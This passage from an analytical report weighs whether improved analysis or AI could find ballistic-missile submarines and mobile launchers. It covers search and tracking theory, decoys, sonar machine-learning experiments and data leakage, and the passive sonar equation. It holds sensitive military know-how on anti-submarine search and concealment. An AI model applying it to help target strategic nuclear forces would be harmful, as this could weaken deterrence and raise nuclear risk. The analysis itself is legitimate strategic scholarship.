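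Suppose each of the 100,000 cells covers 100 square kilometers, and a submarine moves at five knots in an unknown direction. An hour after its last contact, it is within an area of about three cells, which contain on average 0.003 false contacts at the false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. After a day, it is within an area of about 1,550 cells, which contain on average about 1.6 false contacts. A system that scans every hour could follow the submarine easily, while one that scans once a day would usually pick up at least one false contact in that area and might not detect the submarine at all.

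Thomas Fortmann, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Molly Scheffe put this feedback into an equation for the tracker's error, in a paper in the workshop volume *Surveillance and Target Tracking* (edited by Athans, Davenport and colleagues, 1981). They found apparent instability for some combinations of detection and false-alarm rates. They proposed using their results to choose the detection threshold that makes tracking most accurate, since to their knowledge designers had been setting thresholds without calculating the effect on tracking.

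Stefanick reports a stronger result that Belkin, Schweiter and Wenocur proved in 1988. If the density of false alarms exceeds a threshold, tracking algorithms can become unstable and lose their targets, even with unlimited computing power. The threshold differs for each system, and Stefanick warns that general statements about the limits of tracking are impossible without specifying the sensors, the environment and the target's behavior. The result does not give a threshold for tracking submarines.

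A better algorithm might also move the threshold, because the usual procedure discards information before tracking begins. Each sensor reduces its data to a list of contacts, so a cell just below the detection threshold looks the same as an empty one. By the data-processing inequality, this step can lose information about the submarine but cannot add any. *Track-before-detect* methods keep the weaker data and look for a path along which they add up to a detection. *Incorporating Performance Prediction Uncertainty into Detection and Tracking* (2019) describes one such program, the Likelihood Ratio Tracker, which can combine responses from different sensors and times even when each is below the threshold. *Effect of environmental prediction uncertainty on target detection* (2019) tested it on simulated data from an active sonar system similar to one the Navy uses. Giving the program predictions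 of the sonar's performance improved detection and tracking, even when those predictions contained large errors.

These methods also need communication hardware. Track-before-detect requires sensors to send some or all of their raw data rather than tiny contact reports. Stefanick notes that this puts heavy demands on the communication network and gives the defender another target to disrupt. If an attacker's underwater drones could send only short messages, they would have to discard most of the information at the sensor, however capable the attacker's analysts were.

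Even a tracker that never loses its target has limited accuracy. Under the Cramér-Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) is at least 1/J, where J is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probability of the data changes with the quantity being estimated. If a sonar measures bearings with normally distributed errors of one degree, the best estimate from 100 independent measurements of a fixed bearing has an error of 0.1 degrees, or about 90 meters at a distance of 50 kilometers. Halving that error takes 400 measurements. *Cramer-Rao bound for passive localization of a moving source in ocean acoustics* works out the bound for a moving source and a vertical array. *Performance Bounds for Passive Synthetic Aperture Sonar* (1989) calculates it for a ten-hydrophone array towed at different speeds, which matters because towing the array changes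 the data it collects. Prior knowledge, such as a submarine's maximum speed, can reduce the error below the simple bound, but a bound that counts this knowledge as further information still applies.

### The gap between practice and the limit

These theorems limit what an analyst can get from a given set of data, but they don't show that a navy's existing data contain too little information to find a submarine. Those data can contain far more information than analysts now extract. Suppose a submarine reports its exact position by radio in a cipher that is breakable in principle. An eavesdropper's recording then contains all 16.6 bits. An analyst who can't break the cipher extracts none of them, while one who breaks it extracts them all from the same recording, without violating the data-processing inequality.

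The theorems apply to the combined data as well as to each sensor's data. The 5 bits in the example might come from sonar alone. Adding satellite images of the port, shipping records and old patrol reports could raise the total, even if each was collected for another purpose. Measurements of the ocean can also help, although they reveal nothing about the submarine by themselves. If the water temperature does not depend on where the submarine is, the recording and the temperature together carry at least as much information about the location as the recording alone. An analyst who knows how the water bends sound can locate a source more precisely from the same recording.

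A better model also helps the analyst use information already in the recording. The calculation of mutual information assumes that the analyst knows exactly what data each possible location would produce. Zurk, Lee and Ward (2003), in *Source motion mitigation for adaptive matched field processing*, tested what better modeling could achieve with real recordings from the Santa Barbara Channel, off California. Their baseline was matched field processing, which compares the recorded sound with what a model of the ocean predicts for each possible location. They changed this method in three ways. They used the physics of sound in shallow water to simplify the noise estimate, so that shorter recordings would suffice. They shifted the data to follow a target moving at an assumed speed. They also used separate information on the tracks of passing ships to make the nulls follow those ships.

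These techniques improved the ratio of signal to background and noise by more than 3 decibels, which in some cases made the difference between detecting the target and missing it. The hydrophones were the same, but the ship tracks were additional data, so not all of the gain came from better analysis of the recordings. Zurk and colleagues also note that the recording must be long enough to provide the snapshots needed to estimate all the separate sources of sound, including the target.

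In 2001, Bruce Newhall of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory simulated the 50-hydrophone array described earlier with four ships moving at 10 to 20 knots, and published the results in *Covariance Matrix Filtering for Adaptive Beamforming with Moving Interference*. The standard adaptive method performed almost no better than one that did not adapt. A method that allowed for the ships' motion reduced the noise by 5 decibels more than the standard method in the median case, half the 10-decibel reduction achieved with perfect knowledge of the noise statistics.

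In the earlier example of the weaker echo, cutting the noise by 5 decibels would raise the chance of detecting each submarine from 18 to 79 percent, with the same 100 false contacts per scan. But a cleverer analyst might not be able to gain all of the remaining 5 decibels. Newhall calculated the upper limit from facts built into the simulation, such as the exact course and loudness of each ship, and some of those facts might be impossible to recover from the recording. The simulation also used a much simpler ocean than the real one.

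Stefanick expects new signal processing to bring improvements, but thinks they are unlikely to make up for the fall in submarine noise. This is an engineering forecast that none of the theorems implies. Testing it would require knowing how many bits existing sensors collect about an SSBN on patrol, and navies do not publish the recordings or sensor performance needed to calculate that.

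## Search theory on area, revisit time and unpredictable hiding

The more a navy knows about where a submarine is, the fewer ships and aircraft it needs to find it, and search theory provides a way to calculate how many fewer. Researchers working for the US Navy began developing search theory in 1942 in response to German submarines in the Atlantic. According to *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001), the mathematician Bernard Koopman joined them in 1943 and gave it a sound basis in probability.

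### The random-search formula

Koopman described each sensor by its sweep width, W, the width of the strip it effectively searches as it moves. A sonar that detects half the submarines within 10 kilometers on either side of its path finds as many as a perfect sensor would in a strip 10 kilometers wide, so its sweep width is 10 kilometers. Sweep width also depends on the target and the surroundings, so it shrinks when submarines get quieter.

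A sensor moving at speed V for time t sweeps an area of WVt. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A. Divide the search into m short stretches, each sweeping an area of WVt/m. If the stretches are independent, each has a chance of WVt/(mA) of finding the target, and the chance that they all miss is

(1 − WVt/(mA))^m.

As m grows, this approaches exp(−WVt/A), so the chance of finding the target is

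P = 1 − exp(−WVt/A).

The ratio WVt/A is the *coverage*. A coverage of 1 is the effort needed to sweep the whole area exactly once. In a random search, that much effort has only a 63 percent chance of finding the target, because some strips overlap and others leave gaps. Each further sweep's worth of effort has a 63 percent chance of finding a target that the earlier effort missed. A 95 percent chance of finding the target requires a coverage of −ln 0.05, or about 3, and a 99 percent chance requires about 4.6. An attacker who wants a 95 percent chance of finding all five of an enemy's submarines needs about a 99 percent chance of finding each one.

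A well-organized search can do better. Frost and Stone call the formula a typical lower bound for a search that tries to cover an area evenly. If the target stays still and the sensor never misses within its range, parallel tracks give a 95 percent chance of detection with a coverage of 0.95. Under Koopman's model of lookouts searching by eye along parallel tracks, the same chance requires a coverage of about 1.6. Planning the tracks better can therefore save at most about two-thirds of the effort at this level of confidence. It saves less against a moving target, which can slip into a strip already searched.

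In the ocean of 10 million square kilometers from the earlier examples, an attacker with 100 underwater drones, each with a sweep width of 10 kilometers and a speed of 20 kilometers an hour, would need about 21 days to sweep an area equal to the whole ocean. A 95 percent chance of finding a given submarine would take about 62 days, and a 99 percent chance about 96 days.

### Trading bits for platforms

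With n identical platforms, the coverage is nWVt/A, so halving the area has the same effect as doubling the number of platforms. One bit of information about the target's location halves the area. For a navy with 50 attack submarines, that is equivalent to adding another 50. Analysis that rules out 90 percent of the ocean supplies about 3.3 bits, which is equivalent to having ten times as many platforms. The 100 drones would then need 6 days instead of 62, or ten drones could do the job in 62 days.

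This is the middle case in the substitution function, with an elasticity of 1. The gains from analysis have no fixed limit at this step, because each further halving of the search area has the same effect as another doubling of the fleet.

This exchange rate holds only if the analysis is certain to be right. If analysts place a submarine in a particular tenth of the ocean, but there is a 20 percent chance that they are wrong, no amount of searching in that tenth can raise the chance of success above 80 percent. To do better, the fleet has to search the rest of the ocean too. Koopman found that the effort in each region should rise with the logarithm of the probability density there. The table applies that rule and gives the effort in sweeps of the whole ocean.

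| Chance that the analysts are right | Effort for a 95% chance of success | Effort for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Analysts who are right 80 percent of the time save only a quarter of the search effort when the attacker wants 99 percent confidence. That accuracy is much less useful to an attacker who must find nearly every submarine than to a rescue service, which can accept it because any saving helps it reach survivors sooner.

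### How fast a sighting loses its value

Information about a moving target's location also decays. In *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem*, Morse (1977) considers a target that is seen once and then lost. If its top speed is U, then after time s it can be anywhere within an area of πU²s². Doubling the time since the sighting quadruples this area, so the searcher loses two bits of information about the target's location and needs a fleet four times as large to achieve the same coverage in the same time.

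If the five-knot submarine in the tracking example is hiding in an ocean of 10 million square kilometers, a sighting still gives about 15 bits of information about its location after one hour and 6 bits after a day. After eight days it gives none, because the submarine could have reached any part of an ocean that size. Coasts and straits slow this loss of information by blocking some of the submarine's routes.

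Revisit time matters for the same reason. A truck that can drive in any direction at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 80,000 square kilometers after four hours, but only within about 3,200 after 48 minutes. Taking pictures five times as often cuts the area to be searched by a factor of 25. On a single road, it cuts the length to be searched only fivefold, because the truck can go only forward or back. On a real road network, the reduction falls between the two, and the actual gain from more satellites also depends on clouds, terrain and the cameras.

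Speed of analysis matters too. If a search begins at time τ after the sighting and the area keeps expanding, the coverage builds up more and more slowly. Adding it up from τ to a later time t gives

P = 1 − exp[−(WV/πU²)(1/τ − 1/t)].

Even if the search never ends, the chance of success can't exceed 1 − exp(−WV/(πU²τ)). Washburn's *Expanding Area Search Experiments* tested this formula against evasive targets and found it an imperfect but reasonably good approximation. The table shows the upper limit for an aircraft that searches at 400 kilometers an hour with a sweep width of 4 kilometers.

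| Delay before the search starts | Submarine at 5 knots | Submarine at 10 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 95% | 52% |
| 6 hours | 63% | 22% |
| 12 hours | 39% | 12% |
| 24 hours | 22% | 6% |

Halving the delay helps as much as doubling the number of aircraft. If software cut a six-hour delay to one hour, it would help as much as having six times as many aircraft. But software can shorten only the analysts' part of the delay, not the aircraft's flight to the scene. A submarine that doubles its speed hinders the search as much as a fourfold delay would, although it also makes more noise. Morse found that persistence helps little. With the best search path, a searcher who continues for as long as the initial delay has already achieved at least 80 percent of the success it can ever expect.

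### Hiding at random

So far the target has moved without trying to outwit the seeker. Game theory covers targets that do try. Suppose a launcher crew hides in one of N cells, and a seeker with no data on its current position can look in k of them. If the crew picks its cell at random, with each equally likely, any k cells have a k/N chance of including it. A superintelligence that looks in 50 of 1,000 cells therefore has a 5 percent chance of success, the same as someone who picks 50 at random. The crew can't guarantee itself better odds, because a seeker who picks cells at random has a k/N chance of finding it wherever it hides.

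More realistic games can have similar solutions. *Discrete Search Allocation Game with Energy Constraints* describes a game in which a submarine chooses its course and speed at the start, while a helicopter chooses where to dip its sonar. John Danskin solved it and found that both sides should spread their choices evenly over the possibilities.

If the crew moves to a new random cell after every round of 50 looks, the seeker needs 59 rounds for a 95 percent chance of finding it. That is 2,950 looks, or about three times the number of cells, as in Koopman's formula. The seeker can improve these odds only by getting more looks or by learning something about where the crew is. With 50 looks in 1,000 cells, 4.3 bits of information are enough to guarantee success if they narrow the possibilities to 50 cells.

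Real forces can't hide completely at random. Submarines have to return to port for maintenance and supplies. Stefanick thinks navies must assume that satellites can detect SSBNs in port, in repair facilities or traveling on the surface between port and deep water. A submarine that dives near its base starts its patrol from a known point, and an enemy waiting nearby can try to follow it. Where the submarine can patrol depends on water depth, the range of its missiles and how well its navy can protect it. The Bohai, from which a Chinese submarine could threaten the northwestern United States, covers only about 80,000 square kilometers. Knowing that a submarine is there, rather than somewhere in 10 million square kilometers of ocean, provides about seven bits of information, although the attacker still has to get its sensors and weapons into defended waters.

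Launchers need garrisons, fuel, fed and rested crews, and roads and bridges that can bear their weight. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) mentions analysts who think AI could make launchers easier to target by combining better surveillance with knowledge of the routines and doctrine that shape their dispersal. For example, suppose a brigade has 1,000 possible hiding places, but its crews use the 100 most convenient ones 90 percent of the time. A seeker who knows this and searches 50 of those 100 has a 45 percent chance of finding a given launcher, nine times the 5 percent chance if crews hid at random.

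However, the seeker can learn such habits only if it has observed many earlier movements and the crews do not change their behavior. Frost and Stone distinguish one-sided searches, in which the target does not react, from two-sided ones, in which it does. A submarine hunt can be one-sided if the submarine's crew does not know about it. A seeker that exploits habits therefore has good reason to keep its success secret. Routines from peacetime exercises may also be a poor guide to wartime, when commanders would have different orders and more reason to accept uncomfortable or inefficient sites.

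A commander can easily counter habits by choosing at random from all 1,000 sites, which brings the seeker's chance back down to 5 percent, although this means longer drives and more wear on the vehicles. Software could help by drawing routes at random from those that meet the limits on fuel, roads and rest, and by checking past movements for patterns that an enemy might notice. It could also time some movements between satellite passes, although moving only in those gaps would create a pattern. Neither random choice nor software removes constraints such as the number of suitable bridges or the location of a port, so the seeker still has to search only the cells the force can actually use.

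### Decoys and deception

Launchers that move randomly to avoid being found can also use decoys to avoid being recognized. If every launcher has nine decoys that look identical to the attacker's sensors, the attacker needs ten times as many weapons or close inspections as it would without decoys. That cancels the savings in weapons from ruling out 90 percent of the locations. But if software can reject 90 percent of the decoys without rejecting any launchers, an average of 0.9 decoys per launcher remains, and the attacker needs only about twice as many weapons as it would without decoys.

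*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argues that AI favors deception. It imagines "fog of war machines," automated planners that would combine decoys, false radio traffic and careful placement of real equipment. They could use generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and both improve as they compete. These networks have produced convincing photographs of people who don't exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think militaries could adapt them to imitate the sensor signatures of important targets.

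Their main argument is that the hider has better data. It can measure its own launchers from every angle and test its fakes against them, while the seeker has to work from incomplete and possibly false observations. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can spoil these by adding artificial oddities to its real signals. The hider also does not have to imitate anything in particular. It could present the seeker's sensors with scenes that neither people nor machines can interpret.

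Lin, reviewing Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, adds two of its arguments that more sensor data may not help. The first is that a seeker needs a theory of which data to trust, and any data used to test that theory could also be false. The second comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Many different arrangements of forces can fit the same observations, and finding the right one can take an impossibly long time even on very fast computers. For example, there are about 3.6 million ways to match ten contacts in one scan with ten in the next, and about 13 trillion ways to link them across three scans.

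The complexity argument is weaker than it may seem. Lin points out that the result applies to the worst case, which a commander may never face. Good approximations can also take far less computing than perfect solutions. Computers can match contacts between two scans without trying every combination, and trackers use approximations for longer sequences. Geist and Blumenthal reply that approximations rest on assumptions that a deceiver could exploit, and that wrong assumptions would mislead even a superintelligence. That is true, but a more capable analyst might notice sooner that its assumptions were wrong. Their argument shows that deception could work, but not how often it would.

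There is little public evidence on how well AI-made deception works against military sensors. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes rapid development of generative AI that can fake radar, acoustic and thermal signatures, but it is a legal discussion, not a test. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a RAND report by Zachary Burdette, Geist and five others, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception. Because Geist co-wrote it, the report is not independent support for his view. Geist and Blumenthal themselves warn that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless, and that better deception could help attackers as well as defenders.

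### When only the seeker has advanced AI

Much of Geist's argument depends on the hider having capable AI too. People who think intelligence would be decisive usually assume that one side is far ahead, so it matters which defenses would still work despite such a gap.

Of the ways to hide, random movement would keep its value best against a more intelligent seeker. A crew can choose its hiding place by rolling dice, and no seeker can predict a fair roll. People who try to act randomly without dice usually leave patterns, which advanced AI might find even if their own commanders could not. Tunnels, quieter machinery and jamming would also keep much of their value, because they reduce the information that reaches the seeker's sensors.

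Decoys are more vulnerable. A decoy fools every analyst only if it produces the same data as the real launcher in every sensor observing it. An inflatable launcher might match the real one in a photograph but cool faster after sunset or leave shallower tracks. Lin argues that the hider can use its own simulators to test countermeasures, because it knows its forces better than the attacker does. But it may not know which details the attacker's software uses. A less advanced hider could run every test it could think of and wrongly conclude that its decoys were perfect. It could protect itself better by putting real launchers and decoys under identical covers, which would leave the attacker fewer differences to study.

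The seeker's advantage might also be temporary. Lin notes that earlier improvements in detection and defense led to countermeasures. For example, air forces responded to radar with jamming, low-level flight and chaff (clouds of reflective strips). This history is a good reason to expect hiders to respond, but they must realize they are vulnerable and have time to act.

### A model of the race

The only formal model here of a race between detection and concealment is in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, December 2025). It covers countries that try to build nuclear weapons in secret, which is a different problem from hiding existing forces. Concealment starts with a score of 20 and detection with 50, and the difference between them shows which is ahead. Concealment grows along a smooth curve up to a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in occasional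 jumps. In the slowest of the three scenarios, concealment doubles about every three years at first and overtakes detection after about six.

The model converts the gap between the detection and concealment scores into a chance of detection. That chance is about 98 percent when detection is ten points ahead and about 12 percent when concealment is ten points ahead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within a decade, assuming an average of one secret attempt every 20 years worldwide. The last column also assumes large, early investments in detection.

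| Initial doubling time for concealment | Usual improvements in detection | Large, early improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

If more countries try because concealment is far ahead of detection, the figures for the fastest case rise to 76 and 59 percent. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can keep up with moderate progress in AI but not with extremely rapid progress.

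The model's scores and growth patterns are assumptions judged plausible, not measurements, and the model is presented as a way to organize thinking rather than to predict. Its results depend heavily on the assumption that AI speeds up concealment smoothly while detection waits for occasional upgrades. A model in which AI sped up detection and hiders waited years for new submarines could give the opposite result.

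The percentages also don't carry over to deployed forces. Inspectors can expose a secret weapons program by finding one facility, whereas an attacker has to find nearly every submarine and launcher at about the same time. A secret enrichment plant also stays in place after inspectors find it, while a submarine moving at only five knots could be anywhere within almost 10,000 square kilometers six hours after a sighting.

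## Experiments that improve the analysis and keep the data fixed

Researchers can measure direct substitution by analyzing the same recordings or images in two ways and comparing the results. Most published experiments compare a neural network, a program that learns to recognize patterns from examples, with a person or a simpler program.

Better analysis can do the same work faster. It can also make fewer mistakes about targets that show up clearly in the data, such as confusing a tanker with a tug, and it can detect targets that nobody could find in the same data before. Finding submarines on patrol depends mostly on this last kind of gain, because searching faster doesn't help if no program can pick out the submarine's sound. Speed matters more against mobile launchers, which may drive away while analysts are still studying the image.

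### Faster searches of satellite images

The best-documented gain in speed comes from a University of Missouri study, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), which compared two ways of searching about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China for air-defense bases. The area contained 16. Three students with several hundred hours of experience with satellite images searched by eye, taking an average of 60 hours each. In the second search, a neural network trained on 94 Chinese bases outside the area picked out candidates covering 0.15 percent of the land, and four novices then checked them in an average of 42 minutes. For equal areas, the second search was about 80 times faster.

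The 42 minutes includes only the time people spent, although SpaceNews reported it as the computer's search time. The network needed up to six hours on a graphics processor for each of the ten parts of the area, after up to eight hours of preparing the images. More processors would shorten this.

Accuracy hardly changed. On a score that combines missed sites and false alarms, the novices with the network and the students without it both got about 90 percent. Two experienced analysts who used the network found 15 of the 16 sites with no false alarms, the same result the best student had achieved by eye in 77 hours. The network had detected the site they missed, but the next program in the chain discarded it because there were no other detections beside it. The students had found two sites by eye that were missing from the public list the researchers started with, so the network revealed nothing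 that people could not see.

*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, 2020) reports a follow-up experiment on the same area, which used networks to look for parts of a site as well as the whole and combined the results. This cut the error rate by more than 85 percent and still found all 16 sites.

Air-defense sites are much easier to find than nuclear missile launchers. A site typically has four to six launch pads arranged around a center, and the pads remain when the vehicles leave. At the one-meter resolution of the Missouri images, a site 250 meters across covers almost 50,000 pixels, while a launcher 20 meters long and three meters wide covers about 60. A launcher that parks under trees also leaves no pattern of pads.

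Software can recognize vehicles in radar images too. Marcum and colleagues cite a program that was 96 percent accurate on MSTAR, a collection of airborne radar images of tanks and other military vehicles. But searching a whole province for a vehicle is harder than identifying one in a single image. The Missouri network examined nearly 20 million overlapping pieces of image, so even one false alarm per 1,000 pieces would have produced about 20,000 false alarms. Accuracy also depends on how many similar types of object the software has to tell apart. *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that correctly identified merchant ships in radar images 88 percent of the time when there were three types and 67 percent when there were five.

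None of these tests involved a defender who hid real vehicles and put out decoys, so they do not settle the earlier argument about whether AI helps the hider or the seeker more.

### Ship recognition and leakage

Most public sonar experiments use recordings of civilian ships, and the usual task is to identify the type of ship from a few seconds of noise. One popular collection, DeepShip, has about 47 hours of sound from 265 ships off western Canada. Another, ShipsEar, has 90 recordings of 11 types of vessel.

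Neural networks appear to have nearly solved the problem on these collections. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, retrained a model built to understand human speech. The retrained model was correct about 99 percent of the time on both collections, while standard image-recognition networks scored 92 to 97 percent. On DeepShip, it made a sixth as many errors as the best of those networks.

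These scores are probably too high because of *leakage*, which occurs when the training data contain information about the test answers. Huang and colleagues cut the recordings into five-second clips and used 80 percent for training, apparently allowing clips from the same recording to appear in both the training and test data. Clips from the same recording share the same ship, distance and background noise, so a network can score well by recognizing the recording, without learning what tankers have in common.

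Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, measured the effect. They trained the same type of network with recordings divided randomly between the training and test sets, and again with all of each ship's recordings in only one of the two sets. They did this for DeepShip and two other collections from the same Canadian hydrophones, including their own new collection, UniqueShip.

| Collection | Accuracy with random division | Accuracy on ships not in the training set |
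|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip | 83% | 67% |

Guessing would get 25 percent on DeepShip, which has four types of ship, and 20 percent on the other two.

Keeping each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set does not prevent leakage, because the same ship may appear in several recordings. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) matched 92 DeepShip test recordings to named ships and found that 74 percent came from ships that were also in the training set. Its program had to tell familiar types of ship from unfamiliar ones. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 71 when the examples of familiar types were ships from the training set, and 54 when they were new ships. According to *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*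 (2026), nobody can check the commonly used set of ShipsEar clips for leakage, because the set does not say which recording each clip came from.

Better analysis still helps when there is no leakage. On the same UniqueShip recordings, the best combination of network and sound processing was 67 percent accurate and the worst was 58 percent. Hashemi and colleagues also found that doubling the number of ships in the training set added about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound added about one. If that trend held, the better analysis raised accuracy as much as training on roughly ten times as many ships would have. A navy could not record ten times as many Chinese SSBNs, because China has only six.

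Accuracy also falls in new waters. When Huang and colleagues trained their programs on DeepShip and tested them on passenger ships from ShipsEar, the standard networks identified only 53 to 70 percent of full recordings. The speech model identified 97 percent, and 80 percent of five-second clips. This test is better evidence than the 99 percent scores because its recordings came from a different place. But it included only passenger ships, so a program that labeled every recording "passenger" would have scored 100 percent.

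Recognizing an individual ship is harder, and closer to the task of identifying which submarine a navy has found. Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, tested this with recordings of 40 ships on separate voyages past the hydrophones. A neural network ranked the right ship first in 25 percent of trials, compared with about 2 percent for guessing. An older kind of program, which matches the steady tones of a ship's machinery, did so in 26 percent. Combining the two raised the figure to 35 percent, which suggests that each detected something the other missed.

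Removing duplicate recordings of the same voyage lowered Tyagi's scores by 16 to 21 points, so this error in the data affected the scores more than the choice of program did. Both programs did little better than guessing on unfamiliar ships recorded by a different hydrophone network. Tyagi blames a shortage of ships recorded on more than one occasion rather than the design of the neural network.

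These results provide little evidence about submarines on patrol. The ships in DeepShip were within two kilometers of the hydrophone, and researchers identified them from their radio transponders. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) notes that ships this close give a strong signal, and that an earlier network did worse when trained on a mix of ships at several distances. A submarine is also much quieter. If it emitted a ten-thousandth of a freighter's acoustic power, and sound spread evenly in all directions, it would be as loud at 20 meters as the freighter at two kilometers.

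A submarine also makes different sounds from a freighter. Much of a freighter's noise comes from bubbles that form and collapse around its propeller, which a submarine moving slowly at depth can largely avoid. Navies have their own recordings of submarines and much larger hydrophone arrays, but they keep the results secret. A network trained on those recordings might do much better on submarines than the public networks would.

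### Fainter sounds from the same hydrophones

A program can identify a submarine only after something has detected it. The most direct public test of detection, *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (Bossér, Lundberg Nordenvaad and colleagues, 2024), used better statistics and no neural network. The researchers recorded an underwater drone as it approached eight hydrophones in the Stockholm archipelago, and ran several tracking programs on the same recording.

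The standard program looks for directions that are louder than their neighbors and passes on only a list of contacts. The new program uses track-before-detect, so it keeps the weaker data. It also learns the pattern of the background noise from a recording made without the drone, and allows for sudden bursts of noise. The researchers made each program as sensitive as they could without getting false tracks from that recording.

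The standard program detected the drone at 250 meters and the new one at 390. A version that modeled the background noise but not the bursts detected it at about 325 meters, though it later lost the track for a time. In this small case, better analysis detected a target between 390 and 250 meters that the standard program missed in the same recording. The detection range increased by 56 percent, and in the search formula, a 56 percent increase in sweep width has the same effect as 56 percent more platforms.

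The result comes from one approach by one drone, in water 30 to 45 meters deep, and the best naval software may already be better than the standard program. Further gains from this technique also seem limited. In simulations, the new program could detect a signal 4 decibels weaker than the standard one, and Bossér and colleagues put the theoretical gain from track-before-detect at about 6 decibels. Under the simulation's rule for how sound fades with distance, 6 decibels would increase the range from 250 meters to about 540. A tenfold increase would take 18 decibels, though less in deep water where sound fades more slowly. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) similarly concludes that AI brings evolutionary, not revolutionary, advances in passive sonar.

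A more recent experiment produced more striking results but is weaker evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Evidence*, connected a sonar-processing network to a language model and tested the system on two-minute recordings of simulated targets 3 to 25 kilometers from a ring of 32 hydrophones. The system detected all 1,440 targets, including those with a thousandth of the noise's power, and raised no false alarms in 288 recordings without a target.

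Li and colleagues did not compare it with a conventional detector, which might have done just as well. If the noise at each hydrophone is random and independent, adding up the power from the target's direction for two minutes gives a *d* of about 11 for the faintest targets. The detector in the earlier example needed a *d* of only 4.4 to find 90 percent of submarines. Part of the background in the test was real ocean noise, which is harder to handle, but most of the frequency band contained artificial noise.

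The system raised no false alarms in 288 trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, each scan of an ocean divided into 100,000 cells would produce about 1,000 false contacts. The system also judged distance poorly. Its estimates were off by an average of 8.8 kilometers, while answering 7.5 kilometers every time would have been off by an average of 6.8. Moreover, the training and test targets were at the same set of positions in the same simulated ocean.

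The AI in these experiments is far less capable than the systems in the debate about superintelligence. The language model used by Li and colleagues has four billion parameters and Tyagi's network has fewer than five million, both small by current standards. A much stronger system might invent a better method of detection instead of just learning from examples. Researchers could test this now, because Bossér and colleagues have published their recordings and code. They could use a leading AI model to write a program that detects the drone beyond 390 meters without raising more false alarms, and try it on new recordings. A navy could do the same with secret recordings of its own submarines, whose positions it knows.

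## Engineering assessments of submarine detection

In simulations, the improved tracking program from the Stockholm experiment detected signals 4 decibels weaker than the standard program could. How much such a gain would help a navy depends on how quickly sound fades with distance, how noisy the sea is and how much water the navy has to search. Engineers have combined these factors to estimate how long a hunt for SSBNs would take and how many submarines or drones it would need.

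### How sound travels in the sea

Sound power covers such a wide range that engineers measure it in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten, and an increase of 3 decibels roughly doubles it.

Sound gets weaker with distance mainly because it spreads out. Near its source it spreads in all directions, like a growing sphere (*spherical spreading*), and loses 20 decibels with each tenfold increase in distance. Farther away, the surface and the seabed keep it from spreading up or down, so it spreads only sideways, like a growing cylinder (*cylindrical spreading*), and loses 10 decibels with each tenfold increase. Losses in real seas often fall between the two, but they can exceed both in shallow water, where a soft seabed absorbs sound.

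Seawater also absorbs sound and turns it into heat. The loss is about one decibel per kilometer at 10,000 hertz, but only about a thousandth of a decibel per kilometer at 100 hertz. Long-range listening therefore depends on low-frequency sound, such as the hum of pumps and turbines, and high-frequency active sonar has a short range. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of the Yellow Sea in which a 10,000-hertz sonar had a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometers, depending on the season and the sonar's depth.

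Sound also bends toward water where it travels more slowly. Its speed in seawater is about 1,500 meters a second, and higher where the water is warmer or the pressure greater. In much of the deep ocean, sound travels slowest about a kilometer down. Sound that starts near that depth keeps curving back toward it and can travel for thousands of kilometers. Sound from near the surface often curves downward and leaves a *shadow zone*, where a ship's sonar may miss a submarine only a few kilometers away. Submarine crews measure the water temperature and choose their depth accordingly. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how these paths will shift as the sea warms.

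Finally, the sea is noisy. Ships cause most of the low-frequency noise, and wind and waves cause most of the noise at higher frequencies. Stefanick reports that noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian SSBNs patrol, growing ship traffic has recently raised the noise by about 10 decibels a decade.

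### The passive sonar equation

Engineers put these effects together in the passive sonar equation:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT.

Every term is in decibels. SL, the source level, is how loud the submarine is one meter away. TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones. NL is the noise level around the hydrophones. AG, the array gain, is how much an array improves the signal-to-noise ratio by listening in one direction at a time. DT, the detection threshold, is the signal-to-noise ratio needed for a chosen chance of detection at a chosen false-alarm rate. If SE, the signal excess, is above zero, the chance of detection at that false-alarm rate is at least the chosen one.

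A submarine's builders and crew control how much noise it makes. The ocean determines the transmission loss and background noise, although a searcher can reduce the loss by moving closer. Better analysis can raise the array gain by suppressing noise from passing ships, and can lower the detection threshold with a better detection algorithm. A longer array also raises the gain, and more listening time also lowers the threshold.

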